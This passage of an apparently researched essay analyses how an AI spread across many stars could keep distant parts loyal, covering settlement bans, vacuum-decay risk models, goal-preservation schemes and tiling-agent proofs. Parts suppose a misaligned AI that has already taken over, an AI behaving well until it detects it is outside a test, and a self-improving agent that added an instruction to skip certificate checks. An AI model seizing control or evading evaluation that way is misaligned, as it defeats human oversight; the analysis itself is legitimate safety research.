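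*An Alien War Nightmare* (Hanson 2022, reprinted in *Our Future*) describes how an attack might succeed. Hanson expects the side with more resources near the fighting to win. A civilisation that taxed its interior heavily could build up a large force at its border, and its neighbour might surrender or flee without a battle. This would work only if defenders had a fairly small advantage and armies could move without using too many resources. Hanson thinks that moving them faster than about 2 per cent of light speed might take enormous resources. At that speed, an army would take 212 years to travel from Earth to Proxima. Seeds can travel much faster because they are tiny and grow from local material when they arrive.

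If Hanson is right about the resources required, the authority at home could send out settlers much faster than it could send soldiers after them. It might do better to send a small seed that builds an army near the rebels, but that army would be one more autonomous part that the authority had to trust.

If defenders had the advantage, central control would be hard, but the galaxy could still be peaceful. As Forethought notes in its nightwatchman proposal, each star could then govern itself without much fear of conquest. If attackers had the advantage, the centre could punish colonies, but colonies could also attack the centre. The centre would be especially exposed if it had kept its industry around one star, because every colony would know where that star was. So this advantage would not necessarily help a single ruler, unless the ruler stayed much stronger than everyone else or always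 struck first.

### When contact ends for ever

The expansion of the universe will eventually prevent messages between distant galaxies from arriving, not just delay them. Galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together are moving apart, and the expansion is speeding up. A signal sent too late towards a distant galaxy will never arrive, because the space ahead of it grows faster than the signal can cross it.

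The integral that Kipping uses for waves of probes also gives the limit for light. With standard estimates of the expansion rate and of the amount of matter and dark energy, a signal sent now can reach only galaxies that are at present within about 16.7 billion light-years. A reply has to cover the same distance as the signal, measured on a scale that expands with the universe. We could therefore eventually get an answer to a signal sent today only from galaxies within half that limit, or about 8.3 billion light-years. An expedition flying at nearly the speed of light might reach a galaxy between the two limits, but no report of its arrival could ever get back to us.

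Contact with nearer galaxies will last longer. The next table gives the latest time a signal could leave and still arrive, based on the same estimates.

| Distance of the galaxy today | Last chance to send a signal that will arrive |
|---|---|
| 16.7 billion light-years | Now |
| 10 billion light-years | In about 9 billion years |
| 5 billion light-years | In about 21 billion years |
| 1 billion light-years | In about 49 billion years |
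| 10 million light-years (the nearest groups of galaxies) | In about 130 billion years |

Hanson's essay gives a similar date for the final separation of galaxy clusters, roughly 100 billion years from now. The physics paper *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* reaches the same general conclusion, that civilisations in such a universe will be able to observe less and less.

Gravity holds the Milky Way together and binds it to Andromeda, so the expansion of the universe will never cut off contact between colonies in these two galaxies. An authority trying to govern more distant galaxies would face delays of millions or billions of years long before it lost contact with them. Losing contact would make little practical difference to its control, except that it could no longer correct a mistake, however long it was willing to wait.

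Under Bostrom's definition, whether an authority counts as a singleton depends partly on which other powers it can reach. Suppose an AI settles a thousand groups of galaxies, and one authority in each becomes independent. While these authorities can still reach one another, none is a singleton, because each has independent powers within reach. Once the expansion of the universe has put them out of causal contact, each could be a singleton, although nothing inside any of them has changed. Even if they had all kept the same goals, they would be a thousand singletons rather than one, because none could prevent a threat to another.

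### Forbidding settlement

A ruler who expected to lose control of colonies might decide not to establish any. Hanson predicts that a strong world government would be tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. *AGI and Lock-in* likewise says that a dominant institution would watch for threats, including settlers who leave its domain. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could carry out the necessary surveillance because its loyal AIs would far outnumber everyone else.

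Several people have noticed that a ban on leaving Earth would itself require something like a world government. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to delay settlement until a world government exists, but it would not be for an AI that had already taken over.

The ban would have to work every time, because one group that escapes and keeps expanding can undo all the successes. Hanson calls this the single-failure problem and adds that it gets worse as colonies become more numerous and distant, and as technology improves. If the chance of an escape were 1 in 1,000 each year, the ban would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be below 1 in 1.4 million.

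Escape might also take few resources by the standards of an advanced civilisation. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. If it took an hour, the share for one star would be around 10¹⁹ joules, or about 2 per cent of the energy humanity now uses in a year. A civilisation that captured much of the Sun's light might not notice the loss, so the ruler would probably do better to monitor launch equipment than to look for missing energy.

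One escape would not defeat the ban immediately, because the ruler could chase the ship. If the ship flies at speed v₁ and pursuers follow T years later at speed v₂, they catch it at a distance of

v₁ × v₂ × T ÷ (v₂ − v₁)

with speeds as fractions of the speed of light and the distance in light-years. If the ship flew at 10 per cent of light speed and the pursuers at 20 per cent, they could set out 21 years late and still catch it before Proxima. If the ship flew at 90 per cent and the pursuers at 99, they would have to leave within about five months. This assumes that they know where the ship is going and can stop it when they get there.

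If the chase failed, the ruler could abandon the ban and use its greater resources to settle most other stars first. It might then still control far more territory than the defector. But a single defector would have led it to create scattered colonies of its own, which the ban was supposed to prevent.

Hanson has no confirmed example of a lasting ban on expansion. He suggests that if aliens are behind some UFO sightings, they must have kept such a ban in force for millions of years, but the alien explanation is a large assumption. He also admits that a civilisation that banned expansion would be at a great disadvantage if it met one that hadn't. He expects such a meeting to be about a billion years away, so rulers might not worry about it much.

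Ćirković objects on moral grounds to banning settlement. He expects humans to become much more diverse even if they stay on Earth, so anyone who fears diversity enough to forbid settlement would have to suppress diversity on Earth too. He considers such repression worse than the danger. This objection would not deter a misaligned AI, but his other one might, because he also argues that a civilisation in one place is easier to destroy.

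The ban would be easier for an AI to enforce than for a human government in at least one respect. If the AI had removed or replaced everyone else, only its own parts could escape. Parts that shared its goals would presumably see the reason for the ban. The danger would come from a part whose goals had changed, or from one that shared the AI's goals but thought the ban was a mistake.

### Staying compact

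A civilisation might also stay in one place by choice. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, argues that advanced civilisations are more likely to improve how they use what they have than to keep expanding. *Galactic Gradients*, an earlier paper, likens such a civilisation to a small, highly efficient city-state rather than a colonial empire. Ćirković developed the idea mainly to explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens, but it also describes an AI that would rather stay unified than control a galaxy.

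*Fermi's Paradox* (2009) mentions a related proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, in which large-scale expansion is unsustainable and civilisations grow very slowly or not at all. It also rejects the common saying that life fills every available niche as a reason to expect interstellar settlement. This seems right for a single AI, because natural selection can't act on a lone candidate that doesn't reproduce.

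The historical evidence for compactness is less convincing. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* says that colonial expansion has been the exception in human history. It attributes the longevity of Chinese civilisation and the Roman Catholic Church to an understanding of the limits of resources and communication. But the Church spread over most of the world when letters still took months, and China grew through conquest as well as settlement. Both could equally be evidence that an institution can last while its members are far apart.

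A compact AI could communicate with little delay and inspect all its parts, but it would give up nearly everything else in the galaxy. It would also need to leave the Solar System eventually, because the Sun will destroy or scorch the Earth within several billion years. As a compromise, the AI could occupy the few neighbouring systems that Finnveden and colleagues describe. This would protect it against the loss of one star, but each system would still have to run itself for years at a time.

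How attractive it is to stay compact depends on what the AI wants. If it wanted to solve a particular set of problems or protect a particular place, one star might be plenty. If it wanted as much of something as possible, staying compact would mean giving up an enormous amount, and it would probably accept a considerable risk of disobedience in order to expand. Staying compact also works only if all the AI's parts agree to stay. Otherwise, it would have to ban them from leaving.

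### Bringing resources home

Some people have suggested that a government could use other stars without settling them, by sending machines to collect material or energy and bring it back to the Solar System. This would be less efficient than using the resources on the spot, but the government might prefer a smaller amount under its control to a larger amount held by colonists it couldn't govern.

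The energy needed to move the material limits how fast it can travel. Hydrogen releases about 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy when it fuses into helium. Accelerating the same hydrogen to 1 per cent of the speed of light takes less than a hundredth of that energy, so a shipment could be well worth sending. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, the launch would take about 70 per cent of the fusion energy, even with a perfectly efficient launcher and before counting the energy needed to slow the shipment down. Shipments would therefore be slow. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, hydrogen from Proxima would arrive after 424 years, and hydrogen from 1,000 light-years away after 100,000 years.

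Beaming energy home would be faster. An infrared laser with an aperture about 100 kilometres wide could, in principle, focus its light from Proxima onto a receiver 1,000 kilometres wide near the Sun. But the laser would also be a weapon pointed at the Solar System, controlled by a machine more than four light-years from anyone who could switch it off.

The machines would also have to do much of what settlers do, such as finding material, repairing themselves and dealing with accidents without waiting for advice. To reach many stars, they would have to build copies of themselves too. A ruler could make them less intelligent than a colony's AI, or leave out the ability to reproduce, but they would then collect less and break down more often. And if the ruler could trust capable machines to keep sending everything home for thousands of years, it could probably trust them to run a colony. The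 plan makes most sense for a few nearby stars, where simple machines might be enough and the ruler could keep sending parts from home that they couldn't make.

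## How much damage could one deviating part do?

An AI whose colonies run themselves might accept losing a few of them. If one colony in a million changed its goals and could harm only its own star system, the AI would still have almost everything it wanted. It would lose far more if a single colony could start something that spread from star to star.

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that there are probably dangers that could ruin a spacefaring civilisation of any size, such as an attack by hostile self-replicating machines, the rise of a hostile superintelligence, or vacuum decay, a change in empty space. Settling many stars protects a civilisation from an asteroid, because the other settlements survive, but not from a disaster that reaches them all. Each additional independent settlement is also one more that could start such a disaster.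 Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end enormous suffering somewhere in the galaxy.

He put numbers on ten dangers and calls those numbers guesses. He gave most of the speculative physics a 10 per cent chance of being possible simply because he was so unsure, and he says a conservative figure would be nearer 1 per cent. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, went through the list item by item.

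| Danger | Could it happen? (Stone) | Would it end a galactic civilisation? (Stone) | Finnveden's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | An advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy them in time |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | No view |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | The 50% ignores whether anyone could trigger it |
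| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | No view |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 50% seems high |
| Changes to the laws of physics | 10% | 100% | No view |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | No view |
| Social collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% | Very broad, and need not spread |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Defence probably beats attack |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Defence probably beats attack |

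Stone concludes that at least one of these ten threats is extremely likely to be real. If they were independent, his figures would put the probability at 99.6 per cent. But the machines, the superintelligence and the aliens are all dangerous mainly if attackers have the advantage in space. If defenders have it, none of the three poses much of a threat, and the probability falls to about 74 per cent, most of it from vacuum decay. Stone later put the probability of the claim in his title at just over 50 per cent.

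### Could anyone trigger vacuum decay?

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a small region dropped to a lower one, the change could spread at nearly the speed of light, altering the laws of physics and destroying everything it reached.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about this and got 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 per cent chance that such a drop is physically possible. Asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could cause one if so, 11 answered 0 per cent and five answered 90 per cent or more. The paper gives the average as 18.8 per cent, but the answers it describes imply at least 25. Hardly any answers were close to the average, so it is a poor guide to what physicists think.

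The five confident respondents reasoned that a determined enough civilisation could do anything that physics allows, and Stone gave Finnveden the same reason for staying at 50 per cent. Finnveden replied that physics also allows a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter to build it from. That seems a good answer, because a state of the world that physics allows may still be impossible to reach.

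Some of the physicists who answered 0 per cent argued that nature would have triggered the decay already, but the fact that cosmic rays have not done so tells us little about whether an engineer could. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) calculates that the smallest seed would need about 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles linked to the field that gives other particles mass. Cosmic rays collide only a few particles at a time, so they could not have produced such a seed. According to *Destroying the universe* (2026), the seed would contain less than a kilojoule of energy, but someone would have to create all the bosons together as a shell collapsing on a single point, which looks close to impossible. The essay gives a galactic civilisation about a 25 per cent chance of being able to trigger decay by any method, mostly because nobody understands gravity at very high energies.

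### Small risks in 100 billion places

Suppose that each of N settlements has a chance p of starting a galaxy-wide disaster in a given century, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Let p be one in a billion and N be 10¹¹, roughly one settlement for each star in the Milky Way. On average, 100 settlements would then start a disaster every century, and the chance that none would in a given century is about 1 in 10⁴³. An AI whose settlements were each 99.9999999 per cent reliable would still be practically certain to lose everything.

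The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's post, calculated that keeping the total risk to 1 per cent a century would require a risk of 1 in 10¹³ at each settlement. Even then, the civilisation would have a 50 per cent chance of lasting about 7,000 years. To last indefinitely, it would have to cut the risk by a constant fraction every century.

Delay prevents the centre from stepping in. If a colony 1,000 light-years away triggered vacuum decay, news of it would reach home at almost the same moment as the destruction. Anything meant to stop the colony would have to be there beforehand.

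### What if every system runs the same AI?

The formula assumes that the settlements fail independently, which is doubtful if they all run copies of one AI. Suppose instead that the AI's design has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a flaw that will make every copy start a disaster. The average number of failures is still 100, but the chance of any disaster is only one in a billion, because the copies would all fail together.

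When one failure is enough to destroy everything, it hardly matters whether 10¹¹ others happen too, so it is much better for the failures to coincide. Independent failures are better when each would ruin only one star system, because the surviving colonies could rebuild the lost one. Identical colonies might all fail together, leaving no survivors to rebuild.

A real AI would face both shared and local causes of failure. If q is the chance of a shared flaw that causes a disaster, and r is the chance that a given system causes one for reasons of its own, the total is

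1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)^N

Local causes could include an accident in an experiment or centuries of learning from different experience. If r were one in a billion, giving every system the same design would barely reduce the risk of disaster, because local failures alone would make it almost certain. Ord makes a similar point about accidents, which increase with the number of worlds even if every world is well-meaning and coordinated.

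Sameness also has drawbacks. One commenter on the post thought that a safe galaxy might require conformity, but worried about what it would do to diversity and freedom. A misaligned AI might not care about either, but it would still be vulnerable to anything that exploited a weakness all its parts shared. Stone gives the example of something like an advanced computer virus.

Ord's book *The Precipice* treats misaligned AI as a danger that would probably reach every planet if it reached one. *Space settlement and the time of perils* objects that a hostile AI or a computer virus can spread only if someone receives it, and that some settlers would have left Earth to avoid contact. This is a fair point about human colonies, but it is less reassuring for a single AI, because its parts would normally receive one another's messages and might accept software updates by radio.

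The settlements also share the same laws of physics. As another commenter, Michael St Jules, pointed out, the chance that a danger is possible sets an upper limit on the total risk. If there is a 25 per cent chance that anyone could trigger vacuum decay, the risk from it cannot exceed 25 per cent, however many settlements there are, because in the other 75 per cent of cases p is zero everywhere.

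### Defending a star system, or running away

Finnveden also had a more general reason for optimism. Settling the stars is slow and difficult, so very capable AIs would probably exist first and, if humans had managed to align them, would have plenty of time to find a solution. Stone hoped so too, but worried that someone might launch a mission too hastily, since a single mission that kept spreading could lead to a galactic civilisation.

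A reader, Sharmake, argued that most of the dangers on Stone's list either allowed some defence or relied on shaky physics. Stone replied that each could probably be dismissed on its own, but that together they convinced him that one or two were real. Sharmake answered that a civilisation with a swarm of solar collectors around even one star would be "virtually invulnerable" unless present physics was badly wrong. His claim is plausible for attacks with ships, machines and lasers, where a defender has time and energy to respond. But vacuum decay is on the list because present physics may allow it, and no amount of energy is known to stop it.

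Hostile machines would travel more slowly than news of them. If they spread at half the speed of light, a system 1,000 light-years away would get up to 1,000 years' warning, and one 10,000 light-years away would get up to 10,000. Stone now thinks that fundamental physics favours defence. In his 2025 post, he expected attackers to win eventually because machines that can study a defence can redesign themselves to defeat it, but the defenders could redesign their weapons too.

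A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that a superintelligence governing all settled territory could use backups elsewhere to restore whatever a local disaster destroyed. Stone replied that nearly all the dangers he described either spread by themselves or have unlimited range, so they would reach the backups too.

Some probes or settlers might survive a disaster by fleeing it. Jelle Donders suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at almost the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so no disaster could catch them all. Another reader, Dan Keys, replied that speeds don't add up in this way. If two probes leave home in opposite directions at 70 per cent of light speed, each recedes at 94 per cent of light speed as measured from the other, and a signal can still pass between them. Donders then proposed that a disaster would consume the middle of the settled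 region while a thin shell of settlers stayed ahead of it. In a universe that was not expanding, a disaster spreading at light speed would eventually reach the shell too. It would catch a probe flying at 99 per cent of light speed with a lead of 1,000 light-years after 100,000 years.

Cosmic expansion can make the escape permanent, because it eventually carries distant galaxies out of reach. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread between galaxies at the speed of light and assumes that any vacuum decay starts as soon as they arrive. If 100 decays were expected within the reachable region, about 12 per cent of the galaxies would survive, nearly all of them at the frontier, and if 1,000 were expected, about 1.2 per cent would survive. Far fewer galaxies would survive if the settlers were slower. If a galaxy needed a million years to develop the means of triggering decay, the frontier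 would have to average more than 99.99 per cent of light speed, including stops, to stay ahead of the decay.

Stone replied to Donders that, with so much uncertainty, the simplest argument against spreading out is that "we have no idea what we're doing". This supports waiting until we know more physics, but the argument weakens as we learn.

### How many settlements would be safest?

Ord offers a simple model of the trade-off. In each century, every settlement has a chance a of destroying itself and a chance b of destroying them all. Survivors can rebuild any settlement that is lost, so the civilisation ends only if every settlement destroys itself in the same century or one of them destroys everything. With n settlements, the risk per century is

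1 − (1 − aⁿ)(1 − b)ⁿ

Ord sets a at 10 per cent and b at one in a million, both arbitrary. The table gives the results.

| Settlements | All destroy themselves | One destroys everything | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
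| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 63% | 63% |

The first few settlements make the civilisation thousands of times safer. After the sixth, each new settlement adds more danger than protection, and at around 100,000 settlements the risk is back to what it was on a single planet.

Making the settlements more trustworthy raises the safest number very little. If b were a million times smaller, at one in a trillion, the safest number would only double to 12, because a dozen backups already give nearly all the protection that backups can. But the civilisation could then have 100 billion settlements before its risk returned to roughly that of one planet.

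The model counts settlements that make their own decisions and can start a disaster. Ord suspects that doubling the population of a well-governed star system would not double the danger, because the system can restrain its most reckless members, but that doubling the number of independent systems might. He also notes that settlements that cannot start a disaster would add little to the risk. An AI would therefore want its systems to be separate enough that no local accident could destroy them all, but to behave alike wherever one wrong decision could have that effect.

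The safest number isn't necessarily the one an AI would choose, because more settlements also bring it more of whatever it wants. Suppose it cares only about how many are still standing after T centuries, and values each equally. Ignoring local losses, it can expect to have about n × e^(−bnT), which is greatest when

n = 1 ÷ (bT)

If b is one in a trillion and the horizon is a million years, that comes to 100 million settlements, and the AI would accept a 63 per cent chance of losing them all. With a tenth as many settlements, the chance would be under 10 per cent. An AI that mainly wanted to survive would therefore stay much smaller than one that wanted to own as much as possible.

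## Can goals be fixed so that distant parts stay in agreement?

An AI with colonies around many stars would want them to behave alike in situations where one colony's bad decision could destroy the others. Error-correcting codes could keep the file containing its goals intact at every star. But each colony would still have to apply those goals to events nobody foresaw, and two colonies could reach opposite conclusions from the same file. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several ways for an institution run by AI to prevent this. Other researchers have studied whether an agent can prove that its successors will share its goals.

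### Storing a mind instead of a text

Written goals leave a lot out. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma raised by new technology, because they recorded too little of their views. An AI could instead store a whole mind that understands the goal, such as an emulated human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders. When an unclear case came up, a distant colony would start a fresh copy of this mind, explain the case and ask for a ruling.

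A fresh copy has experienced nothing since launch, so it can't have drifted. But it has to learn enough about the case to judge it, and the explanation may sway it. If the colonists have moved their minds into computers, for example, somebody must tell the copy what that involved. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies, giving each one the evidence and arguments in a different order, and letting some of them advise on how to brief the others. The copies then discuss the case, and a majority vote can remove differences that are effectively random.

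Voting could do a great deal to keep distant colonies in agreement. Suppose two colonies face the same 100 difficult questions, and a single judge gives the usual answer to each question 90 per cent of the time. If each colony relied on one judge, they would agree on each question 82 per cent of the time, but their chance of agreeing on all 100 would be about two in a billion. With 15 judges each, voting independently, that chance would be over 99 per cent. However, a colony that gave all 15 judges the same slanted briefing would gain nothing from the extra 14.

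Some questions might still divide the judges, or lead well-informed copies to a conclusion that less-informed ones firmly reject. A cautious institution could then choose an option that was certainly not catastrophic, even if far from the best. It could also train a weak AI to recognise and filter out the argument that caused the disagreement, so that no judge saw it again. A colony could send this filter to the others, but they might come across the argument before the filter arrived.

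### Resets and reviews

A colony also needs workers that learn. For short jobs, it can return each worker to a tested state afterwards, much as Shulman proposed for brain emulations. Workers on longer jobs need to remember more, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that versions of an AI that have changed less should review the work of those that have changed more. An AI engineer might spend years on a new reactor, with every design needing approval from copies that had spent far less time on the subject. The reviewers wouldn't need to understand each choice, as long as they could recognise and stop a disaster.

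*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that illustrates why resets might be needed. In their system, one AI agent rewrites another and also rewrites its own method of making improvements. Some of the practice tasks used untrusted security certificates, so the first agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Going back to a version from before the instruction would have removed it, but a colony would have to know how far back to go.

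Reviewers can also test an AI by simulating situations it might face. Finnveden and colleagues think such tests would work fairly well if the testers were at least as capable as the AI, because they would notice any clue that gave the test away. But an AI could behave well until it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a very large number, or a history too long to simulate without a lot of computing power. Several centuries at a distant star might well be too long. The reviewers would then have to inspect the AI's internal computations for signs of its intentions, and they might not be able to understand those computations.

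Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, proposes almost the same tool for the opposite purpose. It agrees that digital minds could preserve values without error for a very long time, and suggests building regular restarts into them so that no AI can entrench its rule. A restart interrupts the AI's control and may give others a chance to act. But if everyone else at the colony is a copy of the same AI, nobody there would use that chance, and the restart just restores the original goals. The group also accepts that its proposal fails against an AI that can redesign itself.

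### Ask the centre, or carry a copy of the goal?

An institution could let every part hold and interpret its own copy of the goal. Alternatively, it could put the interpretation in one place and design the other parts to want whatever that central source wants. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively think that an institution with a very complex goal would prefer the central source, for these reasons:

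- It could spend far more on getting the interpretation right than each part could.
- Reviewers could check a part more easily. What the central source would say about a case has a definite answer, whereas it is hard to tell whether a part's values are close enough to a complicated ideal.
- A part that met an unfamiliar case would want to ask for advice. A part that merely shared most of the goal might go ahead on its own.
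- When the goal gave no clear answer, everyone could follow the same ruling. Parts with their own copies might acquire slightly different values and end up in conflict.

A central source can also fail, which would affect the whole system. One proposed safeguard is to require several sources to agree on a result before anyone uses it.

Finnveden and colleagues recommend centralisation only as far as communication allows, and mention the speed of light as a limit. A colony 1,000 light-years from the centre would wait 2,000 years for a ruling. It could still ask the centre what to do with its star in a million years, but it would have to decide almost everything else itself.

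One compromise is to send each colony a panel of judges with the same stored minds as the centre's, and have the colony's workers obey that panel. Reviewers could still check the workers against definite rulings, and workers could still ask for advice. But the colonies would no longer all follow a single ruling, because panels at different stars would hear different cases and evidence. The centre could broadcast its own rulings, and a colony might treat local ones as provisional until the broadcast arrived, which would work for decisions the colony could reverse.

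Regional centres would shorten the wait but leave the AI with many interpreters. If no colony were more than 50 light-years from a centre, every question would get an answer within about a century. If we treat the Milky Way as a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick, the AI would need at least 15 million centres, and neighbouring ones could disagree.

### When two branches meet again

In *AGI and Lock-in*, every expedition launches with a procedure for settling differences. Settlements too far apart to communicate would have to rely on that procedure.

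Suppose an AI at the Sun sends out two expeditions, East and West, which lose touch. After 100,000 years, their ships arrive at the same empty star on the far side of the galaxy. Both expeditions aim to support as many people as possible, and both carry the rule that a disputed star goes to the expedition whose plan would support more. East wants to build habitats for 10 trillion people. West wants to use the star's energy to run 1,000 trillion people as software.

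If both branches count software people, the rule works well. West gets the star and East accepts this, because West's plan is better by East's own standards. This holds even though the two have spent 100,000 years developing different technology.

But suppose that 60,000 years ago, after an early attempt to copy human minds went badly, East decided that software only imitates people. West's attempts went well. East now concludes that West's plan would support nobody and that the rule gives East the star, while West concludes that the rule gives it to West. Neither branch is cheating, and neither file contains an error. If the two compare digital fingerprints of their files, they will find that every word of the rule matches.

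The branches could appeal to the judges by starting a joint panel, since both archives contain the same minds stored before the separation. Each branch would brief half of the panel. If nearly all the judges agreed, whoever had briefed them, one branch would learn that its founders would have rejected its reading of the goal. That might persuade it, unless it believed it had since learned something the founders didn't know. If each half sided with its own briefers, the original goal probably doesn't settle the question.

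The branches would then need a rule that leaves almost nothing to interpret, such as a random draw. Each side could choose a secret number, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and reveal it once both fingerprints were out, so that neither could change its number after seeing the other's. An even total would give the star to East and an odd one to West. But a draw ignores the merits of the plans. By West's count, the star would then support 505 trillion people on average instead of 1,000 trillion.

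East might also refuse the result, because from its point of view losing the draw means that a whole star supports nobody. It would accept the loss only if its goals put keeping the agreement above winning any one star, or if it expected to lose a war. Pre-written rules are therefore most reliable between branches that still define success the same way.

### Agreement without messages

Parts that can't exchange messages may still be able to predict each other. *Far Coordination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the fact that 2 + 2 equals 4 on Earth and in Andromeda, today and in five billion years. Similarly, two copies of a decision-making program will give the same answer to the same question wherever they run, so each can find out what the other would decide by making the decision itself.

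The post describes two ways for a civilisation to use this when it founds a colony. It could copy its leaders and give the copies the same offices in the colony's government. Or the colony could choose its own leaders, and each side could keep detailed simulations of the other's leaders to consult before making an important decision.

Even exact copies can fail to coordinate if they receive different information. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give an example in which an agent must press a green or a red button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second attempt, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows that it will earn $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability q that its other self chose green, then

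value of green = 10q

value of red = 5(1 − q)

An agent that puts q below one third will choose red, and if it reasons this way both times, it will earn $5 instead of $10. If it had identical information on both attempts, it would know that its choices must match and would pick green. Learning that it is on the second attempt is enough to remove that certainty. The agent can solve the problem by choosing a policy for both attempts in advance. Two colonies could likewise agree on a policy before they separate.

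A policy can't supply missing facts, however. Suppose two distant colonies want to send exactly one ship to a star between them, preferably from whichever has more spare fuel. Each can predict what the other would do with any given amount of fuel, but knows only its own stock, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. If each sends a ship when it has more than 50, there is a 25 per cent chance that both will send one and a 25 per cent chance that neither will. If the nearer colony always sends the ship, exactly one will go, because both have the same star map, but half the time it will come from the colony with less fuel.

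As the leaders gain experience, they also become less like their simulations. *Far Coordination* suggests that home and colony could periodically make new simulations and investigate any surprising differences, perhaps every hundred years or so for a colony at Alpha Centauri and every million years for more distant ones. Where contact is impossible, the post identifies no reliable method except freezing the leaders' values and ways of deciding, or writing them into a constitution that nobody can amend. A civilisation that wants to coordinate at any distance must therefore give up some of its freedom to change.

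As a compromise, it proposes that a civilisation should think for a very long time before settling on a constitution. Colonies could then change freely within its limits, and those in the same galaxy or cluster could synchronise more closely. Colonies would still have to interpret the constitution, so the compromise narrows the range of possible disagreements but doesn't remove them.

### Can an agent prove that its successor will keep the goal?

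A proof would be especially useful to a distant colony, because the colony could check it without contacting anyone. But a prior question is whether an agent would want its successors to keep its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the ability to modify itself is harmless to an agent if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of the change and judges them by its present goal. An AI that wanted to settle a million stars but judged the future by whatever goal it would have by then could change its goal to settling none and be satisfied.

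*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals. It calls them "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor. Approving a successor is difficult because an agent usually can't predict what a cleverer one will do. *Vingean reflection*, an online introduction to this problem, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched for moves and had good reason to believe that its moves would be aimed at winning.

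A stricter agent might require its successor to prove that each action is good before taking it. The agent would then have to show that whatever the successor proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out if both use the same logical system. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

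The agent could avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker system that it can prove sound. But each successor would have to do the same, and the line would eventually run out of reasoning power unless it followed one of the endless chains that logicians have constructed to prevent this. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the same obstacle affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory and computer science use. These logics become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself, and the paper offers two replacements that do not.

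Probabilistic reasoning may be a better solution, because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that certain agents would never prefer to modify themselves. The simplest proof covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once and whose rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. This leaves little to trust, since the agent has already made every future decision. Another proof allows decisions that the agent can't foresee, but each modification may change only one decision, and the agent must know how good its future choices will be before it knows what they are. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They think tiling theorems need much more work before they can provide much practical guidance.

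Proofs already work for narrower guarantees. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming system that can rewrite its own rules, provided each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted program can check. In the paper's example, every existing program must keep giving the same results. The system accepted a change that let programmers use a number as a command to multiply, because ordinary sums still came out the same, but it rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result. An AI could propose both the changes and the proofs without needing to be trusted, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

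A colony could use such a checker to ensure that no redesign removed the limit on how many probes it may build. It couldn't do the same for "protect people" unless someone first defined people and protection mathematically, and if that definition left something out, the checker would preserve the omission too. For now, proof seems much better at preserving a few precise limits than a whole set of values.

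### How likely is all this to work?

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They think the arguments about storing values and fending off rivals are solid, but are somewhat less sure about building loyal AI and keeping it loyal. They know of no specific credible objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift.

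They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think a society probably could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. These estimates concern what is feasible for an institution that invests heavily in stability, not how often separate colonies would interpret a goal in the same way, which is the harder requirement for an AI spread across a galaxy.

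### Stagnation, mistakes and the treatment of minds

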